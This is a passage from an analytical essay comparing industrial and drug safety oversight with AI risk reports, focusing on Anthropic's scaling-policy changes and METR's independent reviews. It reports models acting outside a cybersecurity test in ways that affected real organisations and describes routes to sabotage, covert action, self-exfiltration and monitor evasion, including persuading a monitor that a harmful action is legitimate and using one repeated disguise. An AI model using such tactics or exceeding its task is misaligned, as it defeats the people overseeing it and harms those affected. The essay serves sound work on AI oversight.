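Records are better for cancer drugs because the FDA names the confirmatory trial that each company must conduct and pay for in return for accelerated approval, which the agency has offered since 1992. If the trial fails or never happens, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Tibau and colleagues followed all 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 their status was as follows:

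| Status | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 18% |
| Still provisional | 34 | 20% |

So the promise of later evidence was not empty, since four in five approvals reached a decision. Regular approval doesn't require longer survival, however, as many of the cancer results showed. The record was worse across all types of drug. Research cited by Naci and colleagues found that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

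The arrangement's weakness is that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it grants the approval the company needs. The company is then already selling the drug, and the FDA's main threat is to take a treatment away from seriously ill people. Uses that were later withdrawn stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years. In Naci and colleagues' study of Medicare, about 30,000 patients, 17% of the total, took a drug for a use that later lost its approval.

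A law passed in December 2022 moved some of the pressure to the period before approval by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be "underway prior to approval", or within a set time afterwards. Some evidence suggests this should help. Among the 102 approvals that became regular, the median time to regular approval was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running and 5.6 years when it was not. When Tibau and colleagues included withdrawn drugs, the gap was still about three years.

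The law may save less time than this gap suggests. Part of the gap exists because a trial that starts earlier will usually finish earlier. Companies may also start sooner when they expect good results, and the law can't make a doubtful drug more promising. Even without such a law, 81 of the 102 trials had begun before approval, so the requirement would have changed the timing of only about one in five.

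The FDA used its new power in 2024, when it refused to approve odronextamab, a drug for two kinds of lymphoma, because the confirmatory parts of the trials had not begun enrolling patients (Zettler, 2025, *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*). The company had to fund the harder work before it could sell the drug. Enforcing the rule this way also delayed the drug for patients who might have benefited.

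In early 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on when a trial counts as under way. Without a definition, a company could register a trial, open one hospital site and wait. Draft guidance from August 2025 recommends that randomized cancer trials plan to assess survival even when it isn't their main endpoint, so that the FDA can see whether a drug shortens lives. Such a trial may still be too small to prove a modest benefit, but it could reveal a serious harm.

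Zettler's example of why that matters is olaparib, which the FDA approved in 2014 for a group of ovarian cancer patients after a trial in which all 137 patients took the drug. A later randomized trial found worse survival with olaparib than with chemotherapy, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug for that use.

### Pay that doesn't depend on the metric

A company can also change what it rewards. Paying engineers a salary with no production bonus is the simplest way to follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice to keep bonuses weak. The Navy's engineering authority pays its engineers this way, so its success may come partly from this as well as from its power to refuse.

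Another option is a subjective bonus, set by a panel that reads the hazard analyses, talks to the people who wrote them, and judges how good the work was. This brings unmeasured work into the pay system, but the panel must understand the work and have the staff's trust, because engineers who think it rewards good news will understate hazards in their analyses.

The panel that investigated BP's refineries after Texas City recommended that a significant share of managers' pay depend on process safety. BP briefly went further after the Deepwater Horizon spill, when it based bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety alone. This could signal what the chief executive cared about, but three months is too short for neglected maintenance to cause an accident or for better maintenance to measurably reduce accidents.

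Deferred pay gives managers only a weak incentive to prevent rare industrial accidents. The company holds back part of a manager's bonus for several years and cancels it if a disaster occurs, even if the manager has changed jobs by then. British regulators required banks to defer part of senior managers' bonuses in this way after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose a refinery manager can earn an extra $50,000 by cutting maintenance, and the cut raises the chance of a major accident from 1 in 1,000 a year to 2 in 1,000. The company holds back $500,000 for five years. The cut adds about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident in that time, so the manager's expected loss is

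0.005 × $500,000 = $2,500

A manager who cared only about money would make the cut. To deter this, the company would have to hold back $10 million. Canceling the bonus whenever inspectors found seriously neglected equipment would work much better. If the cut raised the chance of such a finding by 50 percentage points, the manager's expected loss would be $250,000.

That remedy relies on an inspector who knows what neglect looks like and doesn't report to the manager, so pay design can strengthen independent review but can't easily replace it. The direct evidence is also weak, because companies publish their executives' bonus formulas but seldom the hours or money spent on hazard analysis before and after a formula changes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change protected that work.

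### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Trigger | Independence | Sanction | Evidence that it preserved the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety case | Before an installation operates, and when the case changes | Government regulator, with charges paid by operators | Refusal, closure or prosecution | Good for early spending; poor for maintenance later |
| SUBSAFE | Before a submarine goes to sea, and during repairs | Engineers and auditors outside the programme manager's control | No certificate | Excellent outcomes, but no comparison fleet |
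| NASA technical authority | Exceptions to requirements; launch reviews | Engineers outside the project, inside the agency | A recorded objection, which the administrator can overrule | Weak; a few documented cases |
| INPO | A visit about every two years | Industry body using staff from other plants | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | Moderate; better operations, but regulation changed too |
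| Confirmatory trials | Accelerated approval | Government regulator; the company runs the trial | Refusal or withdrawal | Good records of completion; effect of the 2022 law still uncertain |
| Pay design | The yearly bonus, or a later accident | Usually the company's own board | Lost pay | Weak |

The timing of a sanction seems to matter as much as its severity. HSE can close a platform and the FDA can withdraw a drug, but both have found it easier to demand work before they give permission than to enforce a promise afterwards. Closing a platform or withdrawing a drug also harms people, and the company knows that the regulator will hesitate. SUBSAFE avoids some of this difficulty because repairs to the relevant parts require new evidence, so the engineers must give their consent repeatedly during a submarine's life.

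What gets checked also matters. The law protected the offshore safety case as a document, so companies kept producing it, but the physical work behind it suffered, as with the Nimrod. INPO's teams and the drilling rigs' customers inspect the plant and the people, which costs more per visit but gives a company less to gain from good paperwork. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company, would have a similar advantage over someone who only reads its reports.

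Offshore safety cases, SUBSAFE, NASA's authority and INPO may look more effective than they are, partly because they all followed disasters. An industry that has just had a rare accident will probably have fewer in the next decade whatever it does, and the shock may make people more careful for a while even if the new rules are useless.

Researchers also study the programmes that survive. Suppose 20 industries each set up a review board that has no effect, and each industry has a 50% chance of a disaster in the next 30 years. About ten would have a disaster and might then abolish or rename their boards. The other ten would have no disasters, and safety experts would visit their boards to learn from them. A fairer study would start with every such programme founded in a given period, including those that lost their budget or their veto, and compare what each industry spent on safety in its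 worst financial years.

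## AI risk reports and the outsiders who review them

Engineers who don't answer to the programme manager must certify a US Navy submarine before it can go to sea. No AI model needs similar certification. For two and a half years, the closest equivalent at Anthropic was a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company set capability thresholds in advance and said it wouldn't train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had matching safeguards in place.

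In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of its scheme of fixed levels with risk reports, which argue from threats, capabilities and safeguards to a conclusion about overall risk. This looks like the reverse of displacement, since the company took on the harder job of arguing a case. But a weak argument doesn't trigger consequences the way crossing a level was supposed to.

### Why Anthropic moved away from thresholds

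The original policy consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. The company described the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits these rules with getting safeguards built. In May 2025 the company activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on both users' questions and the model's answers. Because the policy made such safeguards a condition of launching, the people building them didn't have to argue for them again at every product deadline. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but its account fits the experience of drug and oil regulators, who also had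 the most leverage before they gave permission.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make a dangerous model look weaker than it was. An outsider could have caught the delay by checking the dates, but only a specialist would have noticed the missing techniques. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing.

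The larger difficulty was telling whether a model had crossed a threshold at all. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the scores could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends the company has more powerful models. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It added the safeguards as a precaution, but a company that isn't sure its model is dangerous will struggle to persuade governments and rivals to act.

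Thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to look too hard for evidence that they had been crossed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund report the company's argument that declaring a higher threshold crossed would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The people who interpreted the tests worked for the company that would have had to add those safeguards or pause.

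Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for AI research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold. But in the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) concedes that ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

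Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing may look suspicious because models were approaching the lower threshold, but Anthropic had already done much of the work that threshold would have required.

Anthropic's remaining reason was competition. It argued that some safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone, and cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that if it paused while others went ahead, less careful companies would take the lead.

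### What the company dropped

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Implied pause in training and release | No implied pause |
| A model reaches the AI research threshold | An affirmative case that risks are acceptable | Pursue goals from a published safety roadmap |
| Protection against theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
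| Overall risk across models | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |

Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That is true of any company.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already thought a pause was unlikely. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the footnote, it would have been under pressure to argue that its model added little to the risk, whether or not that was true. They preferred that Anthropic admit the constraint openly.

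They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a long report finding the risk too high, and then explains why it is going ahead, probably wouldn't face the outcry that would follow a broken public promise to pause.

One of their suggestions is that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Outsiders could check that minimum, and it would protect work that nobody can score from being displaced. Version 3.0 instead has a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself and describes as non-binding. By 2 April it had achieved two of them. One was to launch several ambitious security projects, which the company could count as achieved before any of the projects had improved security. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects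 themselves, which was sensible because the original metric was no longer useful.

In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of nine charges against Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reply from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He defended the changes as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strict biological filters.

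### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's second full risk report came out on 14 August and describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The most capable models it covers are Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model the company has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

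The misalignment section is the closest thing in the AI industry to the infusion pump's safety case. It addresses the danger that a model given wide access inside an organization will use it to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight routes to disaster, from quietly doing poor safety work to escaping from the company's computers, and makes eight claims about them. It calls misalignment "pervasive" if it appears across most situations and "context-dependent" if it appears only in certain ones. The last column is a rough judgement.

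| Claim, in outline | Pages | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be good at acting against oversight unseen | 9 | Test scores, and a judgement that the tests resemble real monitoring |
| 2. Known kinds of misalignment will do little harm | 3 | Recorded cases, and a judgement of how bad they could get |
| 3. Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | 12 | Alignment tests, training experiments and experience with earlier models |
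| 4. Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has noticed will do little harm | 2 | Similar evidence, with more judgement |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop known or context-dependent misalignment from causing a catastrophe | 10 | Tests of the monitoring system, and a chain of reasoning |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Under 1 | Judgement |
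| 7. The list of threats is good enough | 2 | Judgement |
| 8. The risk that somebody builds in misalignment on purpose is low | Under 1 | Judgement of how hard it is and who would want to |

The three most tested claims fill about 31 of the 38 pages, while the explanation of why eight routes are enough takes up two. Anthropic may have most fully developed the parts it could test, or there may be more to report about them.

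Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Anthropic has looked for signs of severe misalignment and hasn't found any, but this is reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't have hidden them. Suppose the chance that a model is severely misaligned is 10% before anyone looks. If the search would expose such a model nine times in ten, finding nothing cuts the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

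If the search had only a 20% chance of exposing a problem, finding nothing leaves the chance that one exists at about 8.2%. A clean record can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how likely the search was to expose a problem, and that likelihood can't be determined from the record alone.

The argument about safeguards has a similar weak point. Anthropic reasons that a model bent on harm would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that it would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring catches 30% of attempts and a model makes ten, the chance of catching at least one is

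1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that had found a disguise that always gets past the monitor could use it in all ten attempts. If there were a 20% chance of that, the figure would fall to about 78%. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separately written versions of a program, which can all fail together.

Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems. The first limitation it lists is that models may be better at covert action than it believes, and another is that they may recognize tests more often than it believes. It also published its model Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch gaps in the reasoning, but a model is a poor independent judge of whether models like it can be trusted.

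### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in small steps. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In an April 2026 update about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it very low "but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report.

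Anthropic gave the cybersecurity incidents, not a test score, as its reason. These included the four break-ins at real companies and a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute reported this on 4 August, but Anthropic had not yet examined the records when it published the risk report ten days later.

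Other parts of the company took a milder view of the break-ins. Calvin's list of charges includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back.

A rating in words can work as a countable metric. Readers can see that "low" is worse than "very low" without knowing what a covert capability is, and most press coverage led with the rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argues that reporters missed the most serious item, in the section on weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on many contractor conversations. Anthropic published its first risk report during that period and later had to correct it.

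A risk report can also reveal a gap like this one, which a score can't. The filters could have passed every test during the eleven months, because the tests would have measured how well they worked when switched on. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have withheld. He adds that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst.

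### Safety cases for AI and their critics

Google DeepMind has published something closer to a traditional safety case, which it applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) sets out the method, which uses five tests of whether a model can reason its way around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation well enough to try. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model that can't pass these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability.

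Engineers call this an inability argument, a safety case built almost entirely on test scores. It doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. But once a model passes the tests for dangerous capabilities, the argument no longer holds, and the company needs a different one about training or safeguards, which is harder to make.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that AI companies have adopted the safety case without the engineering that goes with it. They say that AI safety cases mostly concentrate on the finished model and leave out the system's development and the analysis of its hazards. The Gemini argument is open to this criticism because it covers one hazard and starts after the model exists. Anthropic's August report does somewhat better, since it lists routes to harm and has several pages on whether training could have produced hidden misalignment. But Anthropic wrote the list itself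 and examined the training only after it had happened.

Anthropic's reports share a name with the two-sided risk reports that Greenblatt prefers to safety cases, but all eight of Anthropic's numbered claims are reassuring, and the limitations take up about two pages. A safety case would have contained much the same list. Yet Anthropic also raised the rating and reported the missing filters, neither of which helps to show that the models are safe. Both would have been much harder to include in a report that had to defend a fixed conclusion, as the Nimrod safety case did.

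### Five rounds of review by METR

METR, the nonprofit that estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, has reviewed the company's risk arguments since the pilot report. The terms changed as it went on:

| Reviews published | What METR could see | What Anthropic could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials | Text in its own public report, after METR had commented on the cuts |
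| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Text in its own public report |
| May 2026 | Additional private materials | Text in its own public report |
| 20 October 2026 | The internal August report only | Any part of METR's review, or all of it |
| 5 November 2026 | The private August report, extensive data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information in METR's findings |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set the pattern of an outsider reading the private version of a report and commenting publicly on its argument. Anthropic also asked METR for its opinion of the redactions. Without such a check, a company could redact whatever weakens its case.

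METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR (2026) published one review of the February draft and another of the version it received on 3 March.

In May, METR was blunter about the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Again there were two versions, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text. So the reviews made Anthropic rewrite its arguments, but it is harder to tell from the documents whether they also made it do more safety work.

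*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the eight claims in October. It describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarizes the review in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

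If METR is right, Anthropic's long argument is in substance much the same as DeepMind's short one, and will stop being valid in the same way.

METR's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had estimated how well its models could act covertly using a benchmark that METR thought was a poor proxy for the ability to evade the company's real monitoring. The benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later used in actual incidents. At least one of these incidents also fit the category of hidden, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had called unlikely. METR recommended attacking the entire monitoring system to find its weaknesses, and adding a ninth route to harm, in which AI corrupts the company's own decisions about safety.

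Access to the private report also changed METR's opinion. After reading its examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded, METR judged two of the routes riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version would suggest. Even a careful reader with only the public report would therefore have been too confident. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the blacked-out passages.

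### The factor of two

The November reviews concerned the only threshold that is plainly a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the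 threshold.

A difference of 0.03 has no practical importance, and the estimate is far less precise than that. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. But a threshold of two makes people care whether an estimate falls above or below it. Version 3.0 was meant to solve this problem, but it remained in the part of the policy that kept a number.

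Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Readers can't check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

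The public may therefore have to take an outside review's conclusions on trust, as it does with Porter's experts. It is still an improvement if the experts don't work for the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. It withholds customers' data and legally privileged documents from the evaluators. It usually withholds the design of its models too, because the evaluators also work with its rivals.

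Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic thinks a narrow study needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Anything, minus certain kinds of information that Anthropic can remove |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as in tier 2 |

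Only METR's team is in tier 3. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage contains the kind of information it may remove. METR can then say publicly what access it had and whether it thought the cuts were justified.

With this access, METR's team can check whether people follow the procedures in the report, as inspectors do on an oil platform. Preparing for outside review can also reveal problems. Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins in August while collecting records to send to METR.

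Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR discloses that its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

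The October terms addressed only part of this. A contract now binds both sides, and METR's embedded team is walled off from its other staff. But the team is still small for the number of records it could review. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 conversation records each week, or almost 17,000 per team member. The team will have to choose what to look at, and may need someone at Anthropic to tell them where to look.

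Reviewers' financial ties to AI companies are easier to trace than their friendships. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and check safeguards, and Anthropic pays it directly. In September each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend financially on the company they assess. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source is available yet. Accenture would survive losing one client, but a manager whose unit depended on the contract might hesitate to write a damning report.

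SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, did a narrower trial review, covering the weapons section of the February report. It received the uncut text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut this review as well.

Other companies are at an earlier stage. According to a headline linked by 春夏冬, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's September call for embedded evaluators by saying that his company would do the same. OpenAI, Google and Meta also took part with Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wrote this report itself instead of reviewing someone else's, which avoids the bias Greenblatt worries about,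 but it still depended on the companies for information.

### Who can order a review, and who can stop a release

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has made significant cuts to the report. Williams and Freund thought this requirement so narrow that the company would mostly be "grading its own homework". Two months later, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, ask for an outside review of any risk report. The trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. It must also approve the report itself if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risks other companies already create.

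California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act now require leading developers to write down how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the code of practice under the EU's law calls for a "Safety and Security Report". The contents seem broadly similar to those of Anthropic's risk reports.

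These laws mostly hold a company to what it has written. SB 53, for instance, allows California to fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin accused Anthropic of being the first to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, one that sets no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei defended this too on grounds of flexibility. Under this arrangement, the company's stricter framework is voluntary.

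| Outsider | Independence | Access | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team | Donations pay for it, but it has social ties to AI companies | Close to an employee's | None, though it can publish without approval |
| SecureBio | An outside research body | Uncut report, extra material and answers to questions | None |
| Accenture | Weak, since Anthropic pays it | Narrower than METR's | None |
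| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Part of Anthropic's own structure | Regular briefings from the company | Can order reviews, must approve some reports, and elects most of the board |
| California | Strong | What companies report | Fines |
| European Commission | Strong | What companies report, and what it demands | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the only power in the table that resembles a safety regulator's power to close an oil platform. It covers models on the European market, so it may do little about one like Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. The Commission would also face the difficulty the FDA has with approved drugs, because customers would already be relying on the model by the time the Commission acted.

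INPO's reviewers can't shut down a reactor, but a bad grade from them raises the owner's insurance premium. A bad review from METR has no comparable automatic consequence. Anthropic could release a model even if METR's team said publicly that it was too dangerous. The trust is better placed to act, but it learns about the models largely from Anthropic's briefings. It could ask METR's team to review a model before release and use its power over the board if the review was bad. That would be close to the Navy's arrangement for its submarines.
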